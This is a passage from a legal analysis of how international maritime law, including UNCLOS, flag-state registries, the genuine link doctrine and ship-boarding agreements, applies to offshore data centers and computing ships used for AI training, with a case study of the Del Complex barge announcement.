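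Soons thought that a platform built and run by a government or a state-owned company was linked closely enough to that state for it to have exclusive jurisdiction. For a private platform that no state had authorized, he thought a state could regulate an activity only if the state's nationals carried it out or the activity affected the state's legal interests. He called nationality "only a partial solution". Suppose a Norwegian company owns such a platform, Indian technicians maintain it and a US company rents the servers. Norway could regulate the owner, India its citizens and the United States the customer, but none would have the general authority that a flag state has over a ship.

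A state may still be able to regulate the computing through its authority over the operator. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, describes operators as jurisdictional "hooks" through which their home states can reach facilities abroad. The United States and China, for example, have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. The review adds that control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements, as well as a legal claim.

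Chin and colleagues advise operators to send regulated data to jurisdictions that meet the relevant rules and to reserve offshore facilities for work such as AI training and rendering. That could satisfy a law about where personal data must stay, but it would not avoid a home state's law on AI training.

Some criminal law applies even in places outside every state's jurisdiction. A US statute extends certain federal crimes, such as murder and assault, to any place "outside the jurisdiction of any nation" if the offender or the victim is American. An operator who proved that no state had jurisdiction over its platform would therefore help bring it under this statute, which contains no rules on AI.

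The state that registered or authorized the platform has the best claim to govern it as a whole, while other states keep authority over their own people and companies. If no state registered or authorized the platform, states still have authority over their own people and companies on it, but the operator lacks the protection that a flag state gives a ship. Article 110 lets warships board stateless ships but does not mention platforms, so it is unclear who could board such a platform.

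### On a continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles

Under the 1958 Continental Shelf Convention, a coastal state's rights over its shelf covered only exploring it and using its natural resources. Soons concluded that other states could build there for other purposes if they did not interfere unreasonably with those rights. But the coastal state had so much discretion to decide what counted as interference that a builder nearly needed its consent.

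Article 80 of UNCLOS strengthens the coastal state's position when a platform stands on its continental shelf. Portugal, for example, claims a shelf that extends well beyond 200 nautical miles. If Panama authorized a commercial data center standing on the shelf beyond that distance, the operator would also need Portugal's permission, assuming Portugal's claim there was valid.

Floating platforms are harder to classify. McDonough Monroy thinks the shelf rules are no obstacle to them, which is right for a platform that drifts. But a permanently moored platform uses the seabed to stay in place, so Portugal could argue that it is an installation "on the continental shelf". The operator could answer that the platform floats in high-seas waters, whose legal status article 78 preserves. Portugal would have the better argument if the platform could not operate without its moorings. An operator could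 avoid the problem by holding the platform in position with engines, but the platform would then look more like a ship and need a flag.

### On the international seabed

The international seabed lies beyond every state's continental shelf. UNCLOS calls it "the Area" and declares it the common heritage of mankind. Under article 137, no state, company or person may appropriate any part of it. A company could place a module there but could not acquire the seabed beneath it.

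The International Seabed Authority regulates mining in the Area. Article 147 requires mining installations to follow the Authority's rules, and article 209 covers pollution from "activities in the Area", which the treaty defines as exploring for and exploiting minerals. Neither article gives the Authority power to license or forbid a data center. That could change if the servers were part of a mining operation, for instance if they controlled the machines that collected the minerals.

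The one duty Article 147 places on other users is to have "reasonable regard" for mining, so a company that put modules on a site where the Authority had already licensed exploration could expect objections. This is unlikely for now, because today's seabed modules are in shallow coastal waters and most of the international seabed is several kilometers deep.

### Del Complex

Del Complex, which called itself an AI research company, made the boldest claim to escape every state's jurisdiction. At the end of October 2023, as President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to report on the training of powerful AI models, Del Complex announced the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster. This was supposedly a solar-powered barge in international waters with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, its own security force and the status of a "sovereign nation state".

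Some outlets, including TechRadar's *The first AI nation*, reported the plan as real. Vice's *Is a Rogue AI Company Training Powerful AI on a Barge* concluded that both the AI company and the barge were fake. Del Complex's website described the company as an "alternate reality corporation", sold digital collectibles and showed images with distortions typical of AI generation. Techopedia's *An Independent AI Nation in the Sea to Bypass Regulations* found that the pictures of the barge were altered photographs of the *Estrella del Mar III*, a real floating power plant built for the Dominican Republic.

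The engineering was also doubtful. Data Center Dynamics' *Solar powered AI barges loaded with GPUs proposed to bypass AI regulations* put the power needed at about 100 MW, but that figure matches 10,000 of Nvidia's eight-chip servers, which each draw up to about 10 kW. The announcement specified 10,000 chips, which would need about 13 MW before cooling. Solar panels on one barge could not supply even that much. Later posts added gas and steam turbines to the design.

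Sterling Crispin, an artist and software developer, was behind the announcement. He told Vice he would answer its questions in character as a Del Complex researcher, then described the barge as a way to offer "nation-state-as-a-service". He told Data Center Dynamics that the "alternate reality corporation" had "feet in both worlds". After Vice published its article, he wrote that Del Complex was a legally recognized corporation, that he worked there full-time and that he did not deal in satire.

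Crispin's statements suggest that a company existed, and he showed Vice evidence of a real recruitment campaign on LinkedIn. His statements do not show that anyone was building a barge. His offer to answer in character is the strongest evidence that the announcement was fiction, though he rejected the word "satire". The announcement's legal claim is still worth testing because a real company could make the same claim.

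### Could a barge become a state?

Del Complex cited UNCLOS and the Montevideo Convention of 1933 to support its claim. Even if the barge were a state, article 89 of UNCLOS would prevent it from claiming sovereignty over the water around it. The article is less decisive about the barge itself, because it concerns the sea, not structures on it. *Artificial islands and territory* argues that UNCLOS leaves open whether an artificial island can be territory.

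A floating barge would be unlikely to qualify even if some artificial islands could. Soons recounts that a committee at a 1930 League of Nations conference was willing to treat artificial islands as islands with their own territorial sea, but only if they were true portions of territory and not "merely floating works". In 1958 the United States persuaded governments to narrow the definition of an island to a "naturally formed" area of land, and UNCLOS uses the same words.

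The Montevideo Convention lists four criteria for statehood, which lawyers generally treat as customary law. Del Complex's barge would have trouble with all of them:

- **A permanent population.** Engineers and guards who come aboard for work and then go home are a workforce. A drifting node would have nobody on board at all.
- **A defined territory.** A barge is a movable object, and neither the sea under it nor the seabed below would belong to it.
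- **A government.** Managers can run a barge and enforce company rules, but so can the managers of any oil platform. They would need public authority that didn't come from another state.
- **The capacity to enter into relations with other states.** Selling computing time to governments would not be enough, since ordinary companies do that too.

McDonough Monroy rejects the claim mainly because of how states behave. No state has recognized Sealand, a wartime fort off the English coast whose occupier declared it independent in 1967, and he sees no sign that any will.

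Supporters of *seasteading*, or building permanent communities at sea, have thought about statehood for longer. According to Ranganathan's *Seasteads, Land grabs and International law*, software engineer Patri Friedman and investor Peter Thiel founded the Seasteading Institute in 2008. Fateh argues that recognition as a state depends more on politics than on law, and predicts that the United States will recognize the institute's seasteads once they reach their final form.

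Fateh is right that politics matters, but his prediction is hard to accept. He relies partly on the recognition of Kosovo, which had a large settled population and land territory when it declared independence. His argument also concerns floating cities with permanent residents, so even if it succeeded, it would not apply to a barge full of servers. The institute itself has been more cautious. *Charting the Course Toward a Seasteading Legal Strategy* (Mutabdzija and Borders, 2015) treats full legal sovereignty as a long-term goal. In Opinio Juris' *Seasteading* (2008), an international lawyer wrote that he could anchor a dinghy off New Jersey and declare it a country, but that this would have no political or legal effect.

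Nearby governments have also opposed such claims. In the early 1970s the property developer Michael Oliver had sand piled onto the Minerva Reefs in the South Pacific and proclaimed a republic there. Tonga claimed the reefs within months, and the republic collapsed.

Claiming statehood could make it harder for a platform to do business. *The True Obstacle to the Autonomy of Seasteads* (Balloun 2012) describes a gambling-ship owner off California in the 1940s who called his operation "an offshore independent sovereignty". Senator William Knowland urged the Justice Department to treat it as a sovereignty and apply customs and immigration law to the operators, which would have raised their costs. A government could likewise apply these laws to staff and servers traveling between the shore and a data center barge that declared itself a state.

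McDonough Monroy suggests that Del Complex would do better to register its barges in a country sympathetic to its aims, or to operate them from one. The company would then have to accept that country's authority, but the country's government could object if another state interfered.

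## How do open registries work, and must a ship have a real link to its flag?

The operator of a computing ship can choose among dozens of flags, because article 91 of UNCLOS lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships. Some states mainly register ships owned by their own citizens or companies. An *open registry* accepts foreign-owned ships, and critics call its flag a *flag of convenience*. But article 91 also requires a "genuine link between the State and the ship." If other states could ignore a flag for lack of such a link, buying a registration would give a computing ship little protection.

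### Registering a ship

Suppose a Norwegian company wants to register its computing ship in Liberia. It would go through roughly these steps:

1. The company sets up a Liberian company to own the ship, or enters itself in Liberia's records as a foreign maritime entity. It doesn't need an office or staff in Liberia.
2. It sends the registry proof of ownership, such as a bill of sale, and evidence that any previous registry has released the ship.
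3. A classification society surveys the ship and issues safety and tonnage certificates on Liberia's behalf.
4. The company pays a registration fee, followed by annual charges.
5. The registry issues a provisional certificate, and a permanent one once it has all the documents.

Open registries set different conditions for owners. Panama accepts owners of any nationality and doesn't require a local company, but the owner must appoint a lawyer there as its agent.

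Registries usually base their annual charges on tonnage, a measure of the ship's size. The owner of a ship full of AI chips would therefore pay about as much as the owner of an old freighter of the same size, and the registry would have no extra income to pay for inspecting the chips.

SOLAS also requires ships to carry a Continuous Synopsis Record. Heidar explains that it tracks changes in a ship's flag, ownership, management and classification society. Like the register, the record would not show who rents the servers.

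A company can also choose a flag for a ship it doesn't own. Article 92 allows a ship only one flag at a time, but Barnes describes a common exception for ships on *demise charter*, a lease that gives the customer full control of the ship. Many states let that customer register the ship in another country even though its original registration still exists. A data center company could lease a German ship this way and operate it under the Liberian flag.

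Private companies run some of the largest registries, often from another country. According to allAfrica's *Liberia Widens Lead As World's Top Ship Registry* (2026), a US-based company administers Liberia's registry under the oversight of the Liberia Maritime Authority. Lloyd's List reports that International Registries, a company based in Virginia, runs the Marshall Islands registry. Liberia and the Marshall Islands remain the flag states of these ships, but US law applies to the companies, so the US government could, for example, forbid them to do business with a particular shipowner.

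### The three largest registries

UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), from the UN's trade and development body, measures fleets in deadweight tons, the weight that ships can carry. On 1 January 2026, Liberia had 447 million tons on its register (about 17.7% of the world total), Panama 350 million (about 13.8%) and the Marshall Islands 318 million (about 12.6%). These shares are based on the world total of 2.53 billion tons in Schuler (2026), *A Growing, Aging Global Fleet Faces a New Era of Shipping Disruption*. Most of the owners are elsewhere, with Greek companies owning the most tonnage, followed by Chinese and Japanese ones.

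Owners can also change flags quickly. allAfrica reports that Panama's fleet, measured by internal volume, shrank by 15% between the end of 2025 and September 2026, which put it behind the Marshall Islands. One reason was a dispute over ports at the Panama Canal. After Panama removed operators linked to a Hong Kong company, Chinese authorities scrutinized Panamanian ships more closely, and some Chinese leasing companies refused to finance new vessels until owners switched flags.

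### Open registries vary widely in quality

Inspectors who board foreign ships in port can detain those with serious defects. Two groups of maritime authorities, the Paris MoU for Europe and the North Atlantic and the Tokyo MoU for the Asia-Pacific, publish the results by flag. The table gives detentions and inspections for six open registries from 2023 to 2025, as reported in the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and the Tokyo MoU's *Flag Performance List* (2026).

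| Flag | Paris MoU | Tokyo MoU |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | 167 of 5,166 (3.2%) | 262 of 9,862 (2.7%) |
| Liberia | 276 of 6,319 (4.4%) | 476 of 13,683 (3.5%) |
| Panama | 338 of 5,731 (5.9%) | 1,198 of 26,416 (4.5%) |
| Comoros | 59 of 254 (23.2%) | 25 of 172 (14.5%) |
| Tanzania | 59 of 205 (28.8%) | 57 of 279 (20.4%) |
| Cameroon | 44 of 138 (31.9%) | 52 of 218 (23.9%) |

In Paris MoU ports, inspections of Cameroonian ships led to detention about ten times as often as inspections of Marshall Islands ships. Inspectors look for risky ships, so the figures don't measure the condition of whole fleets. A flag's record can also differ by region. Sierra Leone's detention rate was 5.8% in Paris MoU ports and 13.6% in Tokyo MoU ports. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for either factor to fully explain.

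The Paris MoU sorts flags with at least 30 inspections over three years into white, grey and black lists, as its *2025 Performance lists* (2026) explains. Panama returned to the white list in July 2026 after several years on the grey list, according to The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU "White List"*. Panama had stopped accepting tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old into its registry. Lloyd's List reports that cargo ships and tankers above that age accounted for more than 70% of detentions of Panama-flagged ships from 2023 to mid-2025.

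Open registries aren't necessarily lax, at least about ship safety. The International Chamber of Shipping, an association of shipowners, rates flags on matters such as inspection results and treaty ratification. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registries each had at most one negative mark out of 19.

None of these ratings covers what a ship's servers compute, but a state whose ships often fail basic safety checks is unlikely to be good at supervising computing, which is a harder task.

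### From a condition for recognition to a duty of control

The genuine link began as a response to open registries. In the 1950s the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, was drafting rules for the high seas. Barnes recounts an early argument that states already had to meet minimum conditions for others to recognize their ships' nationality. The main condition was that the shipowner be a national of the flag state or have its corporate home there. That approach lost support because shipping companies could easily move between countries and governments objected to limits on their sovereignty.

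The commission turned to a looser idea, a genuine link between ship and state. In *Nottebohm* (1955), the International Court of Justice had held that Guatemala didn't have to accept a claim that Liechtenstein brought for one of its citizens, because his ties to the country were thin. The commission's 1956 draft similarly required a genuine link "for purposes of recognition of the national character of the ship by other States". Under that wording, Portugal might have been able to refuse to recognize the Liberian nationality of a Norwegian company's computing ship.

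Governments removed those words before they adopted the 1958 High Seas Convention. Barnes attributes the change to concern about sovereignty and opposition from developing countries. The convention still required a genuine link, but it then required the flag state to exercise effective jurisdiction and control over its ships.

The International Court of Justice had a chance to explain the genuine link in 1960 but avoided the question. The IMO's predecessor had left Liberia and Panama off a safety committee that was supposed to include the largest ship-owning nations. The court decided that ship ownership should be measured by registered tonnage, which favored the two countries.

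UNCLOS kept the link in article 91 and moved the duty of effective control to article 94. Neither article defines the link.

In 1986 governments tried to fill the gap with the UN Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships, which covers how far a flag state's nationals should take part in owning, managing and crewing its ships. It needs 40 parties with a quarter of the world's tonnage to enter into force, and it has never come close. Barnes thinks it would make little difference even in force because its conditions are open-ended. The convention's narrow definition of a ship would also leave out most data centers.

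### *Saiga* and *Virginia G*

In the *Saiga* case, Guinea argued that it didn't have to recognize the tanker's Vincentian nationality because the ship had no genuine link with Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. The registration looked weak because the ship's provisional certificate had expired about six weeks before the arrest, but ITLOS accepted that the ship was still Vincentian. In a separate opinion summarized by ITLOS (1999), one judge criticized Saint Vincent's lapses and hoped that its registry and others would improve their laws and be more vigilant.

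Saint Vincent relied on connections that an open registry can easily provide. A local company represented the owner, for example, and classification societies surveyed the ship at least once a year. The tribunal found that Guinea had not proved that the ship lacked a genuine link to Saint Vincent.

The tribunal also held that Guinea would not have been entitled to ignore the flag even if there had been no link. Heidar explains that the tribunal found no definition in article 91 or the surrounding articles, so it turned to the drafting history. Governments had rejected the commission's proposal to make the link a condition for recognition. The tribunal concluded that the requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, and that other states can't use it to challenge a registration.

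In 2014, ITLOS rejected a similar argument by Guinea-Bissau about the *Virginia G*. It held that a state can grant a ship nationality without first having a genuine link to it, but must exercise effective jurisdiction and control over the ship once it is registered.

After these cases, Portugal couldn't treat the Norwegian company's ship as stateless just because its owner, crew and servers had no connection to Liberia. Earlier, in *Lauritzen v. Larsen* (1953), the US Supreme Court noted that the United States had long maintained a similar position, that only the registering state could question a registration's validity.

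### Do these rulings protect weak flags?

Some scholars say the rulings implicitly support flags of convenience, which they blame for weakening safety, labor and environmental standards. Heidar notes that this criticism has become more pressing with the growth of the "shadow fleet", ships that evade sanctions or safety rules. These ships can register in states that are unable or unwilling to supervise them, and when one registry expels them, they often find another. The shipping site Sea and Job describes tankers moving to registries such as Cameroon and Comoros, or to fraudulent ones, after other small states removed them.

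A flag state also answers to no higher authority. Lloyd (2021), in *The United Nations Convention of the Law of the Sea*, asked the IMO and the UN's law of the sea office which of them could make flag states comply with UNCLOS. Both replied that they had no such power.

Lloyd, a sea captain, complains that most flag states don't enforce their national laws on their ships, and doubts that the Bahamas can protect everyone aboard the more than 100 cruise ships on its register. The Bahamas has a good inspection record, with 40 detentions in 1,604 Paris MoU inspections. That record doesn't refute Lloyd, because port inspections don't test whether a flag state would investigate an assault on a passenger, or how well it would control a ship's computing.

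Heidar answered the critics in his April 2026 speech by stressing that the tribunal's rulings were narrow. In both cases, a coastal state wanted to disregard a ship's nationality based on its own judgment, and the tribunal held that it could not. The judges did not have to consider what other consequences might follow if a flag state was unable or unwilling to control a ship after registering it. In Heidar's view, the rulings are compatible with requiring a flag state to have the *capacity* for effective control.

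A speech by the tribunal's president doesn't bind the tribunal, but his account of the two judgments is accurate. Barnes points out that the judgments don't rule out holding a flag state responsible under general international law for failing to control its ships. Portugal might then have a claim against Liberia, even though Portugal still had to respect the ship's flag.

There is also disagreement about whether the link means anything beyond control. Barnes thinks it logical to merge the two, since a state that actually controls a ship can hardly lack a link with it. But article 91's sentence on the link would then add almost nothing to article 94, and courts usually try to give each part of a treaty some effect. Requiring capacity would solve that problem, because a state would need the means to supervise a type of ship before registering one.

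### Due diligence in the 2015 fisheries opinion

If another state brought a claim over weak supervision, the tribunal would probably apply the standard from its 2015 advisory opinion on fishing. A commission of seven West African states had asked what a flag state must do about its ships fishing illegally in other states' EEZs.

UNCLOS doesn't answer that question directly, and scholars had long read article 94 as a rule about seaworthiness, crewing and similar matters. But Heidar recounts that the tribunal held that the article's list of measures is not exhaustive, and that a flag state must also take the administrative measures needed to keep its fishing vessels from undermining its duties to conserve marine life.

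This is a duty of *due diligence*, which means that the flag state must make its best efforts but does not guarantee the result. One illegal catch doesn't prove a breach. The flag state has to do three things:

- prohibit its ships from fishing illegally in other states' zones;
- monitor them and enforce the prohibition;
- investigate when a coastal state reports a violation.

The opinion helps a state that wants more oversight of computing ships, because the tribunal treated a ship's activities as part of what the flag state must supervise. But the tribunal tied this duty to conservation obligations elsewhere in UNCLOS. The treaty contains no obligation about computing, so a claimant would have to find one in another source.

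A flag state's duty to act against one of its ships would be easiest to establish for a cyberattack. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. A ship isn't territory, but the flag state has exclusive authority over it on the high seas, so the same principle could apply. If Finland gave Liberia evidence that someone was attacking Finnish hospitals from a Liberian computing ship, Liberia would probably have to investigate and try to stop the attack. Barnes mentions an argument that good faith also forbids a state from registering a ship it knows will be used for illegal purposes, but he thinks such a limit needs specific treaty rules.

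A wave-powered node in another state's EEZ more closely resembles the fishing cases. The 2015 opinion relied partly on the duty in article 58 to comply with the coastal state's valid laws. If a Liberian-flagged node harvested energy off Portugal without a permit, Portugal could argue by analogy that Liberia had a duty to prevent it.

Training an AI model without a license is much harder to fit into the duty, because states have not agreed on an international standard for it. In fishing, by contrast, later agreements help show what a diligent flag state does. Judge Paik explained in a separate opinion in 2015 that UNCLOS often states a general duty and takes its detailed content from other instruments. He gave the example of article 94(5), which refers flag states to generally accepted international regulations.

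Even a widely accepted AI treaty might not bind flag states through that paragraph, because the paragraph covers safety measures and a training run doesn't make a ship less seaworthy. A tribunal could still use the treaty as evidence of what due diligence requires.

For now, a flag state could probably meet its duty by supervising the ship in the ordinary way and responding to reports of specific harm. It would not have to license training runs, count chips or test models. A state worried about dangerous AI could argue that due diligence becomes stricter as risks grow, as ITLOS held in a 2011 opinion on seabed mining. But that state would first need to show that the flag state had a duty to prevent the harm.

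### Auditing a ship's digital systems

In July 2026, Bouyayachen proposed in *Is the Captain a Code?* that the genuine link should include a flag state's ability to supervise and audit the software that helps run its ships. Flag states have traditionally controlled ships through the master, but software and remote servers now make or shape more of the decisions. Some shadow-fleet ships also broadcast false positions to hide their movements.

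On this view, a flag state that can't monitor a ship's automated decisions has, on the face of it, failed to exercise effective jurisdiction. The state could not use opaque software or servers in another country as an excuse. Bouyayachen presents this as a new reading of existing law that needs no new treaty.

The proposal is consistent with *Virginia G* if it tests how well a flag state controls its ships after registering them, but it would conflict with that ruling if a coastal state used a failed audit as a reason to refuse to recognize a ship's flag.

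Bouyayachen writes about software that steers ships or conceals their location. The argument would cover a drifting node's steering system, but a model that a customer trains on board doesn't affect where the node goes. To extend the audit to the servers, a state would have to show that computing is one of the "administrative, technical and social matters" in article 94. Barnes offers some support, since he would read that phrase to include anything that affects a vessel's operations, and computing is arguably the main operation of a ship built for it.

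Such audits would also cost money. An auditor might need records of the chips on board, their power use and who rented them. Liberia's maritime revenue for 2026 was an estimated $30 million, according to allAfrica, or about $4,900 for each of its 6,167 ships. The registry could charge computing ships a special fee and delegate the work to private auditors, much as it delegates hull surveys to classification societies. But AI auditors would have no agreed standard for deciding which training runs to allow, whereas classification societies have detailed standards for steel and wiring.

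A registry that introduced these audits alone could lose its computing ships to a less demanding competitor. Common rules would reduce that risk, but the closest work at the IMO, described in UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), is a set of non-mandatory guidelines on ship registration that the Legal Committee is developing, partly to combat fraudulent registration.

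## What can other states do if the flag state does not act?

Suppose Portugal learns that a Panamanian-registered computing ship in the mid-Atlantic is training an AI model without the license that Portuguese law requires, and Panama does nothing. Portugal could send a warship, but UNCLOS lets a warship board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas only in a few situations.

### The grounds for boarding in article 110

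Article 110 creates a *right of visit*, which allows a warship to board a foreign ship if there are reasonable grounds to suspect one of five things.

| Suspicion | Could it apply to a computing ship? |
|---|---|
| Piracy | Only in unusual cases, such as a crew that hijacks another ship's controls for ransom |
| Slave trading | Not because of the computing |
| Unauthorized broadcasting | No, because it means radio or television for the general public |
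| No nationality | Yes, if the ship has no valid registration |
| The warship's own nationality, hidden behind a foreign flag or a refusal to show one | Yes, but the ship itself must have that nationality, and its owner's nationality is not enough |

The UNCLOS list of grounds for boarding a foreign ship on the high seas does not include unlicensed computing, fraud or hacking. Piracy comes closest to covering a cyberattack, but UNCLOS defines it as violence, detention or depredation committed for private ends by the crew or passengers of a private ship. On the high seas, the target must also be another ship or the people or property on it, so a cyberattack on a hospital ashore would not qualify.

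Article 110 makes an exception for "powers conferred by treaty", so states can agree among themselves on further grounds for boarding ships. Those grounds would not bind a flag state that did not join the agreement.

During a visit, officers check the ship's documents first and may examine the ship further only if they remain suspicious. If the papers show a valid Panamanian registration, officers who boarded only to check the ship's nationality have no reason to search the servers. If the suspicion was unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the boarding state must compensate for any loss, which could be expensive if the boarding interrupted a large training run.

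### Reporting the ship to its flag state

Under article 94(6), a state with "clear grounds to believe" that a flag state has not properly controlled a ship may report the facts to it. The flag state must then investigate and, "if appropriate", fix the problem. In its 2015 fisheries opinion, ITLOS added that the flag state must tell the reporting state what it did.

Article 94 sets no deadline, and the flag state makes the first judgment about what action is appropriate. Portugal would also have to explain what kind of control was missing. A report about a training run would be harder to bring under the article than a report that the ship had no qualified master, and Panama could end its inquiry after finding the ship seaworthy and properly crewed.

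A report to Panama is still worth making, because Panama then can't claim it didn't know the facts if Portugal accuses it of failing in due diligence.

### Suing the flag state

Portugal could also sue the flag state under the treaty's compulsory procedure. As Heidar explains, the case can go to ITLOS, the International Court of Justice or an arbitral tribunal. If the two states haven't chosen the same forum, it goes to arbitration. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands are all parties to the treaty, so Portugal could sue any of them.

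Winning would be harder, because Portugal would have to prove that Panama had failed in its duty of due diligence, and that duty probably doesn't extend to licensing training runs. Portugal would have to frame even a strong complaint about cyberattacks as a breach of UNCLOS, for example of article 94, because these tribunals can't hear a claim based only on another rule of international law.

Litigation is also slow. *Norstar* took more than three years from filing to judgment, while a training run may take a few months. A tribunal can order interim measures in urgent cases, but only to protect the parties' rights or prevent serious harm to the marine environment. In the *Arctic Sunrise* case, about a month after the Netherlands asked, ITLOS ordered Russia to release the ship and the people it had detained. The Netherlands could point to its rights as a flag state, but Portugal would need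 to identify a right of its own that the training run threatened. A general fear of dangerous AI would probably not be enough.

### Getting the flag state's consent

A flag state can give up part of its exclusive authority over a ship. For example, Panama could let the Portuguese navy board a Panamanian ship, and decide separately whether Portugal may search the ship, seize it or prosecute anyone. In drug smuggling cases, article 108 of UNCLOS lets a flag state ask other states to act against one of its own ships.

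Consent is most useful when a flag state lacks the means to act. Few states with open registries have a navy that could reach the mid-Atlantic, but their governments might readily let another state send its officers. It is difficult, however, to get an answer in time.

### Consent in advance: the ship-boarding agreements

To deal with that difficulty for weapons shipments, the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003, a program of cooperation to stop the transport of weapons of mass destruction. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance*, 107 states had endorsed its principles by 2019, but the initiative creates no new law. Its binding parts are separate treaties between the United States and individual flag states. The U.S. State Department modeled these treaties on earlier agreements against drug smuggling.

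Liberia signed the first of these treaties in February 2004 and Panama signed the second a few months later, according to GovInfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (2004). The Marshall Islands followed in August. Belize, Croatia, Cyprus, Malta and Mongolia also signed, as did the Bahamas, Antigua and Barbuda, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines later. All except Croatia run open registries.

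More than half of the world's commercial fleet was subject to such boarding procedures by August 2004, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S., Marshall Islands Sign Non-Proliferation Shipboarding Agreement* (2004). That figure also counted agreements from other partners in the initiative. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands alone had about 44% of the world's tonnage on their registers at the start of 2026.

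The U.S. State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (2004) gives the full text of one treaty. A US request to board a Marshall Islands ship would go like this:

1. Outside any state's territorial sea, the US Navy or Coast Guard meets a ship that claims Marshall Islands nationality. Officers reasonably suspect it of carrying weapons of mass destruction or related materials to or from a state or group of concern.
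2. They ask the Marshall Islands' maritime commissioner to confirm the ship's nationality and authorize a search. The request gives the ship's position and the basis for the suspicion.
3. The commissioner must acknowledge the request immediately and answer within four hours of doing so. The Marshall Islands may search the ship itself, authorize the Americans to do it, join them or refuse.
4. If the commissioner doesn't respond within the four hours, the treaty treats the silence as consent. The Americans may board, inspect documents, question people and search.
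5. If they find evidence, the Marshall Islands has the first right to seize the cargo and prosecute. It can waive that right and let the United States apply its own law.

This *deemed consent* covers a search but does not mention detaining the ship. The four hours also start only when the commissioner acknowledges the request, so if the registry never acknowledged it, the two states could dispute whether the period had begun. The Marshall Islands can also block the boarding by refusing within the four hours, as it might if the registry wanted to protect its customer.

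The treaty also excludes a ship on the Marshall Islands register if its charterer has registered it in a third state outside the agreement. A data center company that leased a ship could therefore avoid the procedure by registering it in such a state.

### Could the existing agreements cover computing?

The treaty with the Marshall Islands defines "related materials" to include equipment and technology "of whatever nature or type" destined for use in developing weapons of mass destruction. AI chips on their way to a foreign weapons program could fit that definition.

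A ship that ran those chips in mid-ocean would be harder to bring under the treaty, which covers *transportation* by ship to or from a state or group of concern. If a computing ship designed a pathogen for a terrorist group and sent the results by satellite, it would not have transported anything to the group. The United States might argue that the servers were equipment being transported, but the argument would be weak if the ship stayed in one area. The treaty would not cover an ordinary unlicensed training run at all.

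### What a computing agreement would need

The ship-boarding treaties rest on a broad consensus that certain buyers should not get certain weapons. A similar agreement on computing would first have to define the activities it targets. "Dangerous AI" would be too vague for a boarding officer to apply. The parties could choose training runs above a stated size that neither government has licensed, or the use of servers to attack computer systems.

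The states would also have to agree on how much evidence a request needs. A navy can often learn what a freighter loaded and where, but a ship that trains a model may look the same from outside as one that renders films. Records of chip deliveries or satellite traffic could support a request, as could information from an insider.

A four-hour deadline may be too long, because someone with remote access could delete the records or copy a trained model to a server ashore well before then. A shorter limit would require the registry to have someone on duty at all hours who could judge a technical request. The registry would also have to keep the request secret from the shipowner, who pays its fees.

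Boarding teams would need different skills and clearer instructions. The agreement would have to specify whether they could shut down the servers or only copy data, and how they must handle the records of customers not under suspicion. A drifting node would have nobody aboard to question, so the agreement would also have to give investigators access to the control room ashore, which may be in a third country. Shipowners would want compensation for mistaken boardings.

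The parties could write all of this into a treaty without changing UNCLOS, but it is less clear why an open registry would sign. In 2004 the United States asked for help against weapons that nearly every government said it opposed. Governments have no similar agreement about AI training, and a registry that signed alone would risk losing business, as it would with audits.

### Removal from the register

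Other governments can also press the flag state to strike the ship off its register. A small state may prefer this to a long investigation, because it can end the ship's claim to the state's protection with an administrative decision.

The IMO's *Guidelines on the Registration of Ships*, which its Legal Committee approved in April 2026, advise each flag state to give itself clear legal authority to remove ships from its register if they break its registration law or its safety, security, environmental or operational requirements. Under the guidelines, a flag state should promptly confirm a deletion when another state asks, and that state can then use the confirmation officially. This confirmation would be valuable to a navy that wanted to board the ship.

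The guidelines are voluntary and cover merchant ships on international voyages. They don't mention computing, but they advise registries to screen owners, operators and financiers against UN sanctions and "relevant national sanctions lists". A government could use that advice by adding a data center company to its own sanctions list and asking registries to refuse the company's ships. Not every government would accept this. The *LEG 113 Meeting Summary* (2026) from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's registry, records that the committee did not reach full consensus on the references to national sanctions.

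LISCR reports that the committee also discussed a ship whose registration a state had suspended, and clarified that a flag state keeps the responsibilities it acquired before deleting a ship from its register. So Panama could not escape a claim about an earlier failure by removing the ship after Portugal complained.

An owner whose ship is removed from one registry may register it under another flag. The IMO calls repeated switching to avoid oversight "flag hopping", and its guidelines encourage registries to share information about the ships they delete. Removal therefore works best when several registries refuse the same ship.

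### A Security Council resolution

The UN Security Council can authorize states to board ships without the flag state's consent if it finds a threat to international peace. In 2016 it let states inspect ships off Libya that they suspected of breaking an arms embargo, provided they first tried in good faith to get the flag state's consent.

The Council could do the same for a computing ship that was helping to build a biological weapon. It would be much less likely to act over a missing license. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based, are both permanent members.

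### Ships without a nationality

A ship is stateless if no state has registered it, if its flag state has removed it from its register and no other has accepted it, or if its registration is fake. Under Article 92, a ship that uses two or more flags "according to convenience" can't rely on any of them, and other states may treat it as stateless. A self-propelled version of Del Complex's barge that flew only the flag of its own invented nation would also be stateless.

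An expired document is weaker evidence that a ship has no nationality, as the *Saiga* case showed, so a navy should ask the supposed flag state before it reaches that conclusion.

Article 110 allows a warship to board a stateless ship but contains no rule on what happens next. Lawyers disagree about whether any state may then seize the ship and prosecute the people on it.

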